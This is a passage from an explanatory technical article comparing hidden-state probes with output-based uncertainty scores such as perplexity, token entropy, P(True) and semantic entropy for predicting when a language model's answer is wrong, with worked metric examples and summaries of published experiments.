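# Probes and uncertainty scores for predicting when a language model's answer is wrong

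## The prediction task, the probes and the scores they compete with

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its wrong answers tend to be as fluent and confident as its right ones, so researchers have built detectors that estimate how likely an answer is to be wrong. A system with a good detector can hold back a doubtful answer, check it with a search engine or pass the question to a person.

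Many detectors work from the model's own computation and need no outside source of facts. Some are probes, which are small classifiers that take as input the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an output. Others are output scores, which use only the model's output, such as the probabilities of the tokens it wrote, the spread of several answers to the same question, or a confidence stated in words. Using a probe requires access to the activations and, in most cases, a set of answers already marked right or wrong. This extra effort is worthwhile only if probes predict errors better than output scores do, and the size of any advantage depends on the dataset, the kind of answer and how researchers run the comparison.

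### The task

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, set the task up in a form that other studies share with small changes. They start from questions with known answers, such as "What is the capital of Connecticut?" with the reference answer "Hartford". The model writes a response to each question. An automatic marker compares the response with the reference answer and labels it right or wrong. The detector then has to predict that label without the reference answer, a search engine or a second language model. It returns one number per response, and a good detector gives wrong responses higher numbers than right ones. (Plenty of papers score confidence instead of risk, which only flips the sign.)

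Different models make different mistakes, so researchers have to build a new labelled set for each model they study.

For most of their datasets, Orgad and colleagues mark a response as right if the correct answer appears in it before any incorrect alternative, and they checked by hand that this rule rarely errs. The rule rejected too many right answers on one dataset, a set of real Google queries with supporting Wikipedia text, so they used a language model to mark that one. They also leave out refusals, since those are easy to classify as incorrect. Marking errors limit every detector's score, but they may not affect all detectors equally. Because a probe is trained and tested on labels from the same marker, it can learn that marker's biases, such as a tendency to reject long answers, which a score that involves no training cannot do.

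### What counts as a hallucination

Much of this research is called hallucination detection, but researchers use the word "hallucination" in different senses. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) traces the early usage to text summarization, where a model "hallucinated" if its summary contained something that the source did not support. In that sense, even a true fact in a summary is a hallucination if the article doesn't contain it, as *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) points out. The meaning changed once people began asking models questions without giving them a source text. According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025), many papers now use the word for any fluent text that is factually wrong by some standard of world knowledge, often an unstated one. A survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*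 (2026), keeps both senses as separate categories: "faithfulness hallucination" for departures from the prompt or the source, and "factuality hallucination" for text that contradicts established facts or that nobody can verify. Work on models that describe pictures still uses the older sense. *VIB-Probe* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), for example, applies the word to text that departs from the image.

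Orgad and colleagues use the broadest definition of hallucination. They cite a survey that counted 31 different frameworks for the concept, and then treat every error as a hallucination, including arithmetic slips, failures of common sense and pronouns that the model resolved by gender stereotype. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, single out what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, in that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked about the target of the drug sotorasib under identical instructions sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. This definition excludes popular misconceptions that the model repeats every time and systematic failures of reasoning.

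Those two definitions favour different detectors, because a method that looks for disagreement among repeated answers cannot catch a mistake the model makes every time. The experiments differ less than the definitions. Farquhar and colleagues still grade their detectors on telling incorrect answers from correct ones, including incorrect answers that come from misconceptions, and they describe the result as a lower bound on how well their method finds confabulations. So in question answering, "hallucination detection" and "error detection" figures often both measure how well a detector predicts whether an answer will be marked correct.

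### Grading the detector

The usual metric is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that the detector ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as riskier than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

If a detector gives two wrong answers risk scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three right answers scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, there are six pairs of a wrong answer with a right one. The wrong answer at 0.9 scores higher than all three right answers. The one at 0.4 scores higher than those at 0.3 and 0.2 but not the one at 0.5. The detector ranks five of the six pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tied pair counts as half a correct pair.

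AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving all five would leave it at 0.83. Researchers can therefore use it to compare perplexity, which starts at 1 and has no upper limit, with a probability between 0 and 1. But a high AUROC doesn't show that the scores are accurate as probabilities. Researchers test that by measuring calibration. If a score is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives a 70% chance of being right are right.

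*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) computes the expected calibration error (ECE) by sorting predictions into ten bins with equal numbers of predictions. The ECE is the average, across the bins, of the gap between the average stated probability and the share of predictions that came true. If a bin holds 100 answers with an average stated confidence of 0.9, and 70 of them are right, that bin contributes a gap of 0.2. The example with five answers has too few for more than one bin. Its risk scores average 0.46 and the share of wrong answers is 0.40, a gap of 0.06. Halving the scores does not change the AUROC but widens the gap to 0.17.

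Good calibration doesn't guarantee a useful detector either. If a model gets 60% of its answers right and a detector assigns every answer a confidence of 0.6, the calibration error is zero, but the AUROC is 0.5 because the detector doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. Kadavath and colleagues therefore also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower is better, and both poor calibration and poor separation raise the score. On a two-way choice, saying 0.5 every time gives a score of 0.25.

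### Hidden states and probes

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, it holds a hidden state for each token, which is a vector, or long list of numbers. The 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 2, one of the models in Azaria and Mitchell's experiments, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per hidden state, so a 20-token response produces 640 hidden states. After the last layer, the model converts the latest token's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. It then picks a token and repeats the process.

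Most probes take a single hidden state as input, so researchers must choose a layer and a token. They usually choose the layer by experiment. Orgad and colleagues trained a probe at every layer and kept the one that did best on validation data, which often came from the middle or later layers. Azaria and Mitchell had expected a similar pattern because they reasoned that the earliest layers process low-level features of the text, while the last layer mostly focuses on predicting the next token.

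The choice of token limits what a probe can predict. A probe at the last token of the question takes little compute, since it predicts the risk of error before the model has written anything. But each hidden state depends only on the text up to that point, so if the model answers "Hartford" on one run and "New Haven" on the next, the probe predicts the same risk both times. It can estimate how likely the model is to get the question wrong, but it can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. A probe on the response can use the last token of the text or the exact answer token, which is the token that carries the answer within a longer sentence.

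The standard probe is logistic regression:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length and b is a single number. The product w·h multiplies each entry of h by its weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid maps w·h + b to a number between 0 and 1. For example, 0 becomes 0.5, 2 becomes 0.88 and −2 becomes 0.12. The output p is the estimated probability that the answer is wrong. Training searches for one direction in the space of hidden states that separates wrong answers from right ones. If the hidden state has 4,096 numbers, training adjusts 4,097 numbers in the probe and leaves the language model's billions of parameters unchanged.

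To train it, researchers set y = 1 for each wrong answer and y = 0 for each right one, and choose w and b so as to make the average of the following loss small:

loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

The loss is near zero when p is close to the label, and it grows without limit as the probe becomes confidently wrong. An added penalty on large weights limits how much the probe fits noise. Orgad and colleagues had up to 10,000 responses per dataset for training, but Farquhar and colleagues trained a similar probe on 400, far fewer than the number of weights. With so few examples, a linear classifier can usually fit its training labels perfectly even if they are random, so a probe should be judged only by its performance on new answers.

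Some probes are nonlinear. An early example, Azaria and Mitchell's SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations), is a small neural network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. To train it, they assembled 6,084 short true and false statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts, such as the true statement "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba". They fed each statement to a language model, recorded the hidden state, trained the classifier on five topics and tested it on the sixth. At the best layer, it classified 71% of statements correctly for OPT-6.7B and 83% for LLaMA 2, compared with 50% for guessing. When they shuffled the labels at random, accuracy on the training data was only 62.5%, compared with 86.4% with the real labels, so the network was not simply memorizing.

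The language model had not written the statements in that experiment, so the task differed from catching a model's own errors. Azaria and Mitchell also tested 245 sentences that OPT-6.7B did write. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, accuracy was at most 64%. The AUROC at the same layer was 0.76, which suggests that the ranking was better than the cut-off. The classifier labelled most sentences true, and when they used 30% of the sentences to choose a stricter cut-off (about 0.88), accuracy on the rest rose to 71%. They also asked GPT-4 to mark the sentences true or false, and it agreed with the human labels on 84% of them. Asking a stronger model is a strong alternative where one is available, but it falls outside the task as Orgad and colleagues define it.

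### Scores from token probabilities

While a model writes an answer of N tokens, it assigns each token a probability given the question and the tokens before it. The product of these is the probability of the whole answer, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log P(answer) = Σ log P(token i | question, earlier tokens), for i = 1 to N

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) treats 1 − P(answer) as the simplest baseline. Long answers look risky on this score whatever they contain, because each further token multiplies the probability by a number below one. Rare words also lower the probability. Azaria and Mitchell found that OPT-6.7B gives the false sentence "Humans don't need water" a probability about 400,000 times higher than the true sentence "H2O is water, which is essential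 for humans".

Perplexity takes the length out by averaging:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log P(token i | question, earlier tokens) )

A perplexity of 1 means that the model assigned probability 1 to every token. A perplexity of 2 corresponds to a choice between two equally likely tokens at each step. Another common score, minimum token probability, uses the lowest of the N probabilities instead of an average. The rationale is that one uncertain token, such as a name or a date, can make an otherwise routine sentence wrong.

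These scores can give conflicting results for the same answer. Suppose a three-token answer has token probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8. Its sequence probability is 0.36, its perplexity 1.41 and its minimum token probability 0.5. Now suppose the model adds five filler tokens, each with probability 0.95, that don't affect whether the answer is correct. The sequence probability falls to 0.28, which makes the answer look riskier, but the perplexity falls to 1.17, which makes it look safer. The minimum token probability stays at 0.5.

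No way of handling answer length is neutral. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) observes that averaging over length assumes that uncertainty is unrelated to length, which is true for some tasks but not others. When the reference answers are short, as in trivia, a long answer may well be more uncertain, and averaging then discards useful information.

Token entropy looks beyond the token that the model chose. At a single position it is

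H = −Σ P(v) log P(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary

and the score for an answer is the mean or the maximum of H over its positions. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Consider a model that gives its chosen token a probability of 0.5. If the other half sits on one alternative, the entropy is 0.69 nats. If it is spread evenly over a hundred alternatives, the entropy is 3.00 nats. Perplexity and minimum token probability cannot tell these cases apart.

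All of these scores are by-products of generating the answer, and Vashurin and colleagues report that such methods often perform on a par with methods that take much more computation. But the scores register doubt about wording along with doubt about facts. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) also stresses that they cannot separate uncertainty that lies in the question, which may have several good answers, from uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge. This matters because only missing knowledge gives much reason to expect an error.

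### Asking the model about its own answer

Kadavath and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, introduced a score called P(True). The model first answers a question. It then receives a new prompt that contains the question, the proposed answer and a choice between (A) true and (B) false, and that ends where the choice should come. The score is the probability that the model assigns to (A). Computing it requires access to token probabilities, so the method does not work as it stands on a service that returns only text. It also requires a second pass through the model, which is usually quicker than the first but still takes considerable time, according to *LM-Polygraph* (2023), the paper on the software library behind Vashurin and colleagues' benchmark.

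The original experiments used models of 0.8 to 52 billion parameters on trivia, arithmetic, story completion, maths word problems and programming. With no worked examples in the prompt, P(True) tended to be close to 50% and was poorly calibrated. Adding examples improved calibration more than it improved the models' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them clearly improved results on short answers, and improved them less on maths solutions and code. Kadavath and colleagues suspect that a model has unusual difficulty judging its own answers because they lie near its boundary between plausible and implausible. Consistent with this, models of every size were better at classifying answers from smaller models.

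The same paper introduced P(IK), for "I know", which is the probability that the model will answer correctly, estimated from the question alone. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each training question. If 20 were right, the question went into the training set 20 times with the label "known" and 10 times with the label "unknown". They then added a new output to the network to predict the label and fine-tuned the entire model along with it. Because a probe leaves the model unchanged, P(IK) is a precursor of the probes rather than a probe in the strict sense. On trivia questions held back from training, the 52-billion-parameter model reached an AUROC of 0.864. Kadavath and colleagues raised a doubt that applies equally to probes at the end of the question. The classifier might be learning how hard a question is in general rather than whether this model can answer it. To investigate,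 they compared two models of similar ability with different training data, and each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's.

Verbalized confidence is simpler still and requires only prompting. The model states a figure, say 80%, with its answer or in reply to a follow-up question, and that figure is the score. Kadavath and colleagues tried training a version for P(IK) in which the model replied with a percentage from 0% to 100% in steps of 10, hoping it would perform better on new tasks. They saw no major gains in early experiments and continued with the added output instead. The stated figure is known to change with the wording of the request. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that most benchmarks nevertheless use a single prompt template, so a weak result for verbalized confidence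 may partly reflect the choice of prompt.

### Semantic entropy

A model may split its probability between "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital" while giving almost none to any other city. Token-level scores count that split as uncertainty. Kuhn and colleagues, at Oxford, designed semantic entropy to exclude such differences in wording, and Farquhar and colleagues developed the method further in *Nature* the following year. The method has three steps.

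1. Sample several answers to the same question. Farquhar and colleagues use ten, drawn at temperature 1, the setting at which the model picks tokens in proportion to their probabilities. (They trim the least likely tokens.) A separate answer, drawn at a low temperature and so close to the model's first choice, is the one they mark right or wrong.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers go into the same group if each entails the other, that is, if the truth of either one guarantees the truth of the other. A language model makes this judgement, and the question goes in along with each answer, because the bare word "Paris" asserts nothing by itself.
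3. Take the entropy over the groups: SE = −Σ P(c) log P(c), where P(c) is the probability of group c.

One can estimate P(c) by adding up the sequence probabilities of the answers in the group. A "discrete" variant uses the group's share of the samples instead. This variant needs no token probabilities, and Farquhar and colleagues found that it performs about as well.

Suppose that ten samples for the Connecticut question fall into three groups: six say Hartford, three say New Haven and one says Bridgeport. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and

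SE = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 ≈ 0.90 nats

The semantic entropy of ten answers is 0 if they all have the same meaning and ln 10, or 2.30, if they all have different meanings. A table in Kuhn and colleagues' paper shows the effect of grouping answers by meaning. If a model answers "Paris", "Rome" and "London" with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.94 with or without grouping. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", the ordinary entropy is still 0.94, but the semantic entropy drops to 0.33.

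The result depends on how well the answers are grouped. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 of their entailment model's decisions by hand and found that 92.7% were correct for trivia answers and 95.5% for answers about a given passage. Some failures are more a matter of judgement than of error. In Farquhar and colleagues' tests, a model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes gave the full date and sometimes only the year. The method put these answers in different groups and flagged a correct answer.

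Semantic entropy has two further inherent limits. When the model repeats a misconception in all ten samples, the entropy is zero, which wrongly indicates a low risk of error. Semantic entropy also overstates the risk on questions with many right answers. Kadavath and colleagues mention, for another purpose, the request to name a composite integer between 1 and 100. A model that picked integers at random would be right about three times in four, but almost every sample would form its own group, so the semantic entropy would be near its maximum.

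Kossen and colleagues estimate that semantic entropy takes five to ten times as much computation as producing a single answer. To reduce this, they train a semantic entropy probe to predict semantic entropy from one hidden state.

### What each method needs

The methods place quite different demands on whoever uses them:

| Method | Access to the model | Answers marked right or wrong | Extra work per answer |
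|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness probe | Hidden states | Hundreds to thousands for training | Almost none |
| Perplexity, minimum token probability | Probabilities of the tokens written | None | None |
| Token entropy | Full next-token distribution | None | None |
| P(True) | Probability of the reply "True" | None, or a few as examples in the prompt | A second pass, plus sampled answers in some versions |
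| Verbalized confidence | Text only | None | None, or one follow-up question |
| Semantic entropy | Token probabilities, or text only in the discrete variant | None | Usually five to ten more answers, then entailment checks |

Access to the model and computing budget limit which methods a user can run. A company that uses a model through a text-only service cannot probe its hidden states, and a company that answers millions of questions a day may not want to generate ten answers to each one.

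The column on marked answers matters most for judging the comparisons between methods. Perplexity is calculated the same way on every dataset, but a correctness probe has usually been trained on answers to the same kind of question it is tested on, and it will use whatever separates right from wrong answers in that dataset. Kossen and colleagues suggest that the probe may learn to recognize a subject on which the model tends to do well or badly. That would raise its AUROC on the dataset even if nothing in the hidden state indicated that a particular answer was wrong, and it would be of little use on questions about other subjects. So when a probe beats perplexity, part of the margin may come from the labels and not from the hidden states.

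The distinction between the two groups is not strict, because some output scores also use labels. Farquhar and colleagues call their version of P(True) supervised "in-context", since its prompt can include up to 20 examples with the correct verdicts. Scores that can rank answers without labels still need labels to be converted into probabilities. Vashurin and colleagues do this by sorting held-out outputs of known quality into bins by raw score and using the average quality in each bin as the calibrated confidence. A researcher could also train a small classifier on perplexity, token entropy and answer length, using the same labels as the probe. Such a classifier would be a stronger baseline for the probe than raw perplexity.

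## What a hidden state could add in principle

Apart from any advantage it gets from labels, a probe seems to have a built-in advantage over output scores because it reads the vector from which the model computes its token probabilities. Whether this advantage is real depends on what information is lost when the score is computed from the vector, and on what a simple classifier can extract from the vector.

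### The information argument

After the last layer, the model rescales the hidden state at each position to a standard size and multiplies it by a matrix, which gives one number, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results. These steps use no other input, so the entropy and the top token's probability at a given position are both functions of a single hidden state.

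A function of the state cannot hold more information than the state does. This is the data processing inequality, which Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, write as follows for a model that chooses among candidate answers:

H(Z | R) ≤ H(Z | S) ≤ H(Z | Ẑ)

Z is the correct answer, R is the final hidden state, S is the list of candidate logits and Ẑ is the candidate with the highest logit. H(Z | R) is the uncertainty about Z that remains given R. Computing S from R, and then Ẑ from S, can lose information about Z but can't add any. An ideal detector would therefore do at least as well with the hidden state as with any score computed from it.

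The first step, from hidden state to logits, need not lose much information. Qwen3-1.7B, one of the small models probed in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026), turns 2,048 numbers into about 152,000 logits. Someone with all the logits could normally recover the rescaled state by solving linear equations. Most of the loss comes later, when a score reduces the logits to one number.

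*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) compares probes with output logits on a task with one-word answers. The models had to say whether a conclusion followed from some premises, and half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered yes every time, so it was wrong on exactly the invalid conclusions. Yet the difference between its logits for "YES" and "NO" separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887, and a probe reached 0.964. The probe's lead of 0.076 shrank to 0.010 in the 4-billion-parameter version and 0.008 in the 8-billion one. On these synthetic logic problems, then, the probe added little to the two logits in the larger models.

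### Why a probe can still lose

The inequality applies to ideal detectors. Logistic regression is not ideal because it can only use a weighted sum of the vector's entries, and entropy is a nonlinear function of the logits. For a yes-or-no question, let z be the logit for yes minus the logit for no. At z = 3 or z = −3, the model gives one answer a probability of 95%, and the entropy is 0.19 nats. At z = 0, the entropy is 0.69 nats. A probe whose only input is z computes wz + b, which at 0 is halfway between its values at 3 and −3, so it can never give the undecided case the highest risk. If errors cluster around zero and the confident answers split evenly between yes and no, entropy detects the errors while the linear probe performs at chance. A real hidden state has thousands of other entries, some of which may rise with entropy, so a probe can often approximate entropy, though a close fit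 isn't guaranteed.

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) makes the general point that processing can "create usable information" for readers with limited computing power. An encrypted message may contain plans, for example, but a reader who cannot break the cipher cannot use them. *Data Checklist* (2024) adds that a processed feature adds no information and only makes existing information easier to use. Entropy is one such feature, and a linear probe cannot compute it.

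The argument also applies to only one position at a time. Perplexity averages over every token in the answer, but a probe usually reads one hidden state. That state can draw on earlier positions through attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, but it doesn't necessarily record how probable each earlier token was. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) notes that a probe on the last token can miss earlier information that predicts the outcome. A probe on a middle layer can also miss information, because later layers bring in more from other positions before the model computes its probabilities.

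Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, tested how much of this record a hidden state keeps. They fitted a linear regression on ordinary sentences to predict the average log-probability of the text so far, using the hidden states at either every token or only the last token of each sentence. They then tested it on three grammar benchmarks. R² is the share of the variation in log-probability that the prediction accounts for, so a perfect prediction would have an R² of 1.

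| Model | R² from the last token's state | R² from the states at every token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.51 | 0.69 |

One state holds a good deal of information about the probability of the whole sentence, but the linear regression misses between 27% and 49% of the variation. The change from ordinary to benchmark sentences may explain some of that. The missing part hardly mattered for judging grammar, since Wang and colleagues saw no consistent improvement when they gave their grammar probe the log-probability as an extra input. A probe for factual errors could well miss more.

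At the end of a question, the hidden state determines only the next token's probabilities. Checking whether ten sampled answers would agree means running the model for perhaps hundreds more steps. Those steps add no outside facts, but they involve computation that the model has not yet done and that a linear probe cannot do. A semantic entropy probe therefore has to estimate the outcome in advance, which is partly possible. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) reports that small probes can recover a label based on semantic entropy from hidden states, and that they do so better in later layers. Villuri and colleagues' smallest model illustrates what extra steps can contribute. Fitting a better threshold to its logit difference raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%, while letting it write out its reasoning first raised accuracy to 90%, about the same as the probe's.

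The hidden state may also contain no information about whether an answer is correct. If a city elects a new mayor after a model's training has ended, the correct answer to "Who is the mayor?" changes, but the model's hidden state for that question stays the same. Kazei contrasts correctness with refusal. The model's own computation determines whether it refuses, so some state must encode that decision, but correctness is a relation between the output and the world that the model need not represent. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make a related argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, that hallucinations arise where incorrect statements cannot be distinguished from facts. A probe might still detect that a name is unfamiliar to the model, but it is much less likely to detect a falsehood that the model learned as firmly as any fact.

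### How much reaches the output

How much a detector loses by ignoring hidden states depends on how much of the output it uses. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) measured this in three vision-language models in *What do your logits know?*. They showed each model computer-generated scenes of coloured shapes and asked for one-word answers to questions such as whether the image contained a blue sphere. They trained linear probes to recover facts about the scene from the hidden states, from the logits for "Yes" and "No", and from longer lists of top logits.

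In Qwen3-VL-8B, the probe on the best hidden state identified the colour of the object in question with 85% accuracy, compared with 12% for guessing among the eight colours. Accuracy was 14% with only the two logits and 84% with as many logits as the model has layers, roughly 30 to 40. Information about the other objects was harder to recover. The average error in counting them was 0.60 from the hidden state, 1.78 from two logits and 0.84 from several hundred, compared with 2.00 for the baseline. In a simulated service that reveals only the top 20 logits for each query, colour accuracy was at most 48%.

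These results are about images, and correctness might be easier or harder to recover with a probe. But perplexity and minimum token probability use one number per position, so they are closer to the two-logit case than to the hidden state. A detector that used forty logits would be harder for a probe to outperform.

The two logits may also contain more information than the linear probes detect. The probes estimated poorly how much noise the researchers had added to an image, even though noise changes the model's answers. If noise makes both yes and no answers less certain, it pulls z towards zero from both sides, and a linear probe cannot detect that pattern.

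Similarly, a probe that finds the right answer in the hidden state after the model has given a wrong one doesn't show that the state holds information the logits lack. In one setting in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a final-layer probe picked the correct candidate on 74% of the trials that the model got wrong, but the correct answer may have been recoverable from the logits as well. Ravulapalli and Chadha give a simple counterexample. The correct answer is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model always gives answer 0 a logit of 0, and it gives answer 1 a logit of −1 when 1 is correct and −2 when it is not, so it answers 0 every time. A probe on the state can find the correct answer on every error, but the same answer can be read from the logit for answer 1.

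They also ran the comparison on a real model, Pythia-1.4B. The model had to recall which of several tasks the prompt had assigned to a given name. One classifier used the final hidden state and another the candidate logits. On 193 trials that the fully trained model got wrong, the difference in their average loss was −0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.179 to 0.162. The hidden state had no detectable advantage, but with only 20 training examples per class, the experiment could have missed a modest one.

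### What a probe's lead may consist of

When a probe beats an output score, its lead may come from any of these sources, or several at once:

- Uncertainty already visible in the output. The probe may pick up the same doubt as the token probabilities but weight it better, for example by ignoring doubt about wording.
- Knowledge that the output hides. The state may contain evidence against the answer that has little or no effect on the probabilities.
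- Question difficulty. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) observes that a probe can succeed across questions by recognizing the hard ones, which is no help in comparing two answers to the same question. Some experiments control for difficulty directly.
- Topic base rates. The probe may recognize a subject on which the model often fails.
- Surface form of the text. When Villuri and colleagues had models write conclusions instead of judging them, ten features of the visible answer, such as its length and format, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.947 for the 4-billion-parameter model, against 0.818 for a probe. The models' errors were often fragments or half-finished conclusions, which are easy to spot.
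- Training on labels. Labels help to select a good function of the state without adding information to it, as *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* points out. A classifier trained on log-probability features gets the same help.

Only hidden knowledge, in this strict sense, requires access to the model's internals. A detector could in principle get everything else on the list from the question, the answer, the token probabilities and a set of labels.

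Topic base rates alone can produce a high score. Suppose a dataset has 100 questions on a topic where the model is right 90% of the time and 100 on a topic where it is right 30% of the time. The model gives 120 right answers and 80 wrong ones, which make 9,600 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. A probe that recognizes only the topic assigns the same high risk to every answer on the harder topic and the same low risk to every answer on the easier one.

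The probe ranks a pair correctly when the wrong answer is on the harder topic and the right answer is on the easier one, which happens in 70 × 90 = 6,300 pairs. In another 3,000 pairs, both answers are on the same topic, so it gives them the same score and gets half credit. It ranks the remaining 300 pairs backwards. Its AUROC is (6,300 + 1,500) / 9,600, or 0.81.

If this probe assigns risks of 10% and 70% to the two topics, it is also perfectly calibrated, but its scores carry no information about an answer beyond its topic. On a dataset that covers only one of the topics, or where the model does equally well on both, its AUROC is 0.5. On the original dataset, it would still have a higher AUROC than an output score that could tell individual answers apart but reached only 0.75 overall.

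In real datasets, some categories of question are harder than others. Kazei's benchmark has 784 questions in three categories, and Qwen3-1.7B answered 62.2% of the well-known ones correctly, 33.3% of the obscure ones and 19.5% of those about events after its training data ended. A detector given only the category would have an AUROC of about 0.68, counting refusals as wrong. The hidden state added only 2.4 percentage points of accuracy over baselines that used the question text and category. For Llama 3.2 3B on PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure subjects, it added about 25 points over such baselines. So base rates and difficulty can explain most of a probe's success in one model and much less in another.

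### Confident errors

The best place to look for hidden knowledge is among the errors a model makes with high confidence. If a model gives every token of a wrong name a probability of 0.98, any score based on those probabilities will rate the answer as likely to be correct. Semantic entropy also misses the error if the model gives the same name in every sample. A detector that catches such an error must be using information other than the token probabilities and the agreement between samples.

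In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) counted wrong answers whose geometric mean token probability was at least 0.95 (a perplexity of at most 1.05). On about 22,000 trivia questions, five base models, trained only to predict text, made between 38 and 104 such errors each. The versions tuned to follow instructions made between 560 and 2,061, or up to 9% of all questions. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 on the base models but only 0.51 on the tuned ones.

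A fixed cut-off at 0.95 misses all of these errors, but a ranking can still use the difference between 0.96 and 0.999. Among the confident answers of two tuned models, the entropy of the final token distribution separated wrong from right with AUROCs of 0.69 and 0.73, while agreement among ten samples had AUROCs of only 0.54 and 0.52. Huang and colleagues' linear probes scored between 0.73 and 0.82 on confident answers from other versions of the models, so it is uncertain how much better the probes are.

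*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) offers a more direct comparison. It calls an error self-consistent if all 15 sampled answers had the same meaning as the model's wrong first choice, and it tests detectors separately on these errors and on the rest, using four models and two datasets. On self-consistent errors, semantic entropy scored between 0.36 and 0.54, and probes trained on the same dataset scored between 0.75 and 0.86. The probes scored 0.07 to 0.21 higher than the best output score for every model and dataset. On the other errors, this difference ranged from −0.02 to 0.06.

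The choice of errors explains part of this contrast. Semantic entropy is bound to fail on errors where all samples agree, so almost any different signal will look good by comparison. The effect on a detector's overall AUROC also depends on how common these errors are. Tan and colleagues found that their frequency stayed about the same or rose slightly in larger models, while other errors became much rarer. Errors where all samples agree therefore make up a larger share of all errors in larger models.

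The probes also scored lower on self-consistent errors than on other errors in every comparison. Tan and colleagues got better results by passing the answer to a second model and probing that model's hidden states. For self-consistent errors by Qwen2.5-7B on science questions, a probe on Qwen's own states scored 0.825, while a probe on the states of Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.874. The larger model had probably learned some facts that the smaller one had wrong, and a probe on the smaller model cannot supply facts that model lacks.

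## Side-by-side tests on short answers

The most direct way to measure a probe's lead over output scores is to run it and several of those scores on the same answers and compare their AUROCs. In most of the tests below, researchers trained the probe to predict errors on questions from the same dataset they tested it on. These are about the best conditions for a probe, because what it learned about the dataset still holds for the test questions.

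### Four models and ten datasets

Orgad and colleagues ran a broad test of this kind on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, using both the base version of each model and the version tuned to follow instructions (the "instruct" version). Three of their ten datasets ask for facts without supplying any text: TriviaQA (trivia), HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) and Movies (who played a named character in a named film). A second version of HotpotQA adds Wikipedia passages, and Natural Questions, the set of real Google queries, also comes with supporting text. Another dataset contains arithmetic word problems.

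The other four datasets allow only a few answers. The task in IMDB is to classify a film review as positive or negative. In NLI (natural language inference), it is to judge whether a premise makes a statement true, false or undecided. In Winogrande and Winobias, it is to identify what a pronoun refers to, and the candidates in Winobias are a stereotypically male profession and a stereotypically female one.

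Most of the datasets had 10,000 questions for training and 10,000 for testing. Winobias had about 1,500 of each, and the maths set had about 2,000 for training and 650 for testing. The models answered in free text, taking the most probable token at each step. Many earlier studies had used worked examples to get a short answer straight away, or had limited the model to a single token. In free text the answer can come anywhere in the response, so researchers have to choose which token to probe.

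### Finding the exact answer token

Orgad and colleagues define exact answer tokens as those whose modification would change whether the answer is correct, ignoring anything the model writes afterwards. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", replacing "Hartford" makes the answer wrong and replacing "iconic" does not. They use this definition to check results by hand. An automatic procedure does the actual searching:

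1. If the question has a fixed set of possible answers, simple text rules find the one the model gave.
2. If the question is open, the procedure looks for the reference answer in the response.
3. If the reference answer isn't there, Mistral-7b-instruct receives the question and the response and copies out the short answer. It gets up to five tries, and the copied text must occur in the response.
4. If no try succeeds, the researchers drop the question. Otherwise a missing answer could itself become a sign of error.

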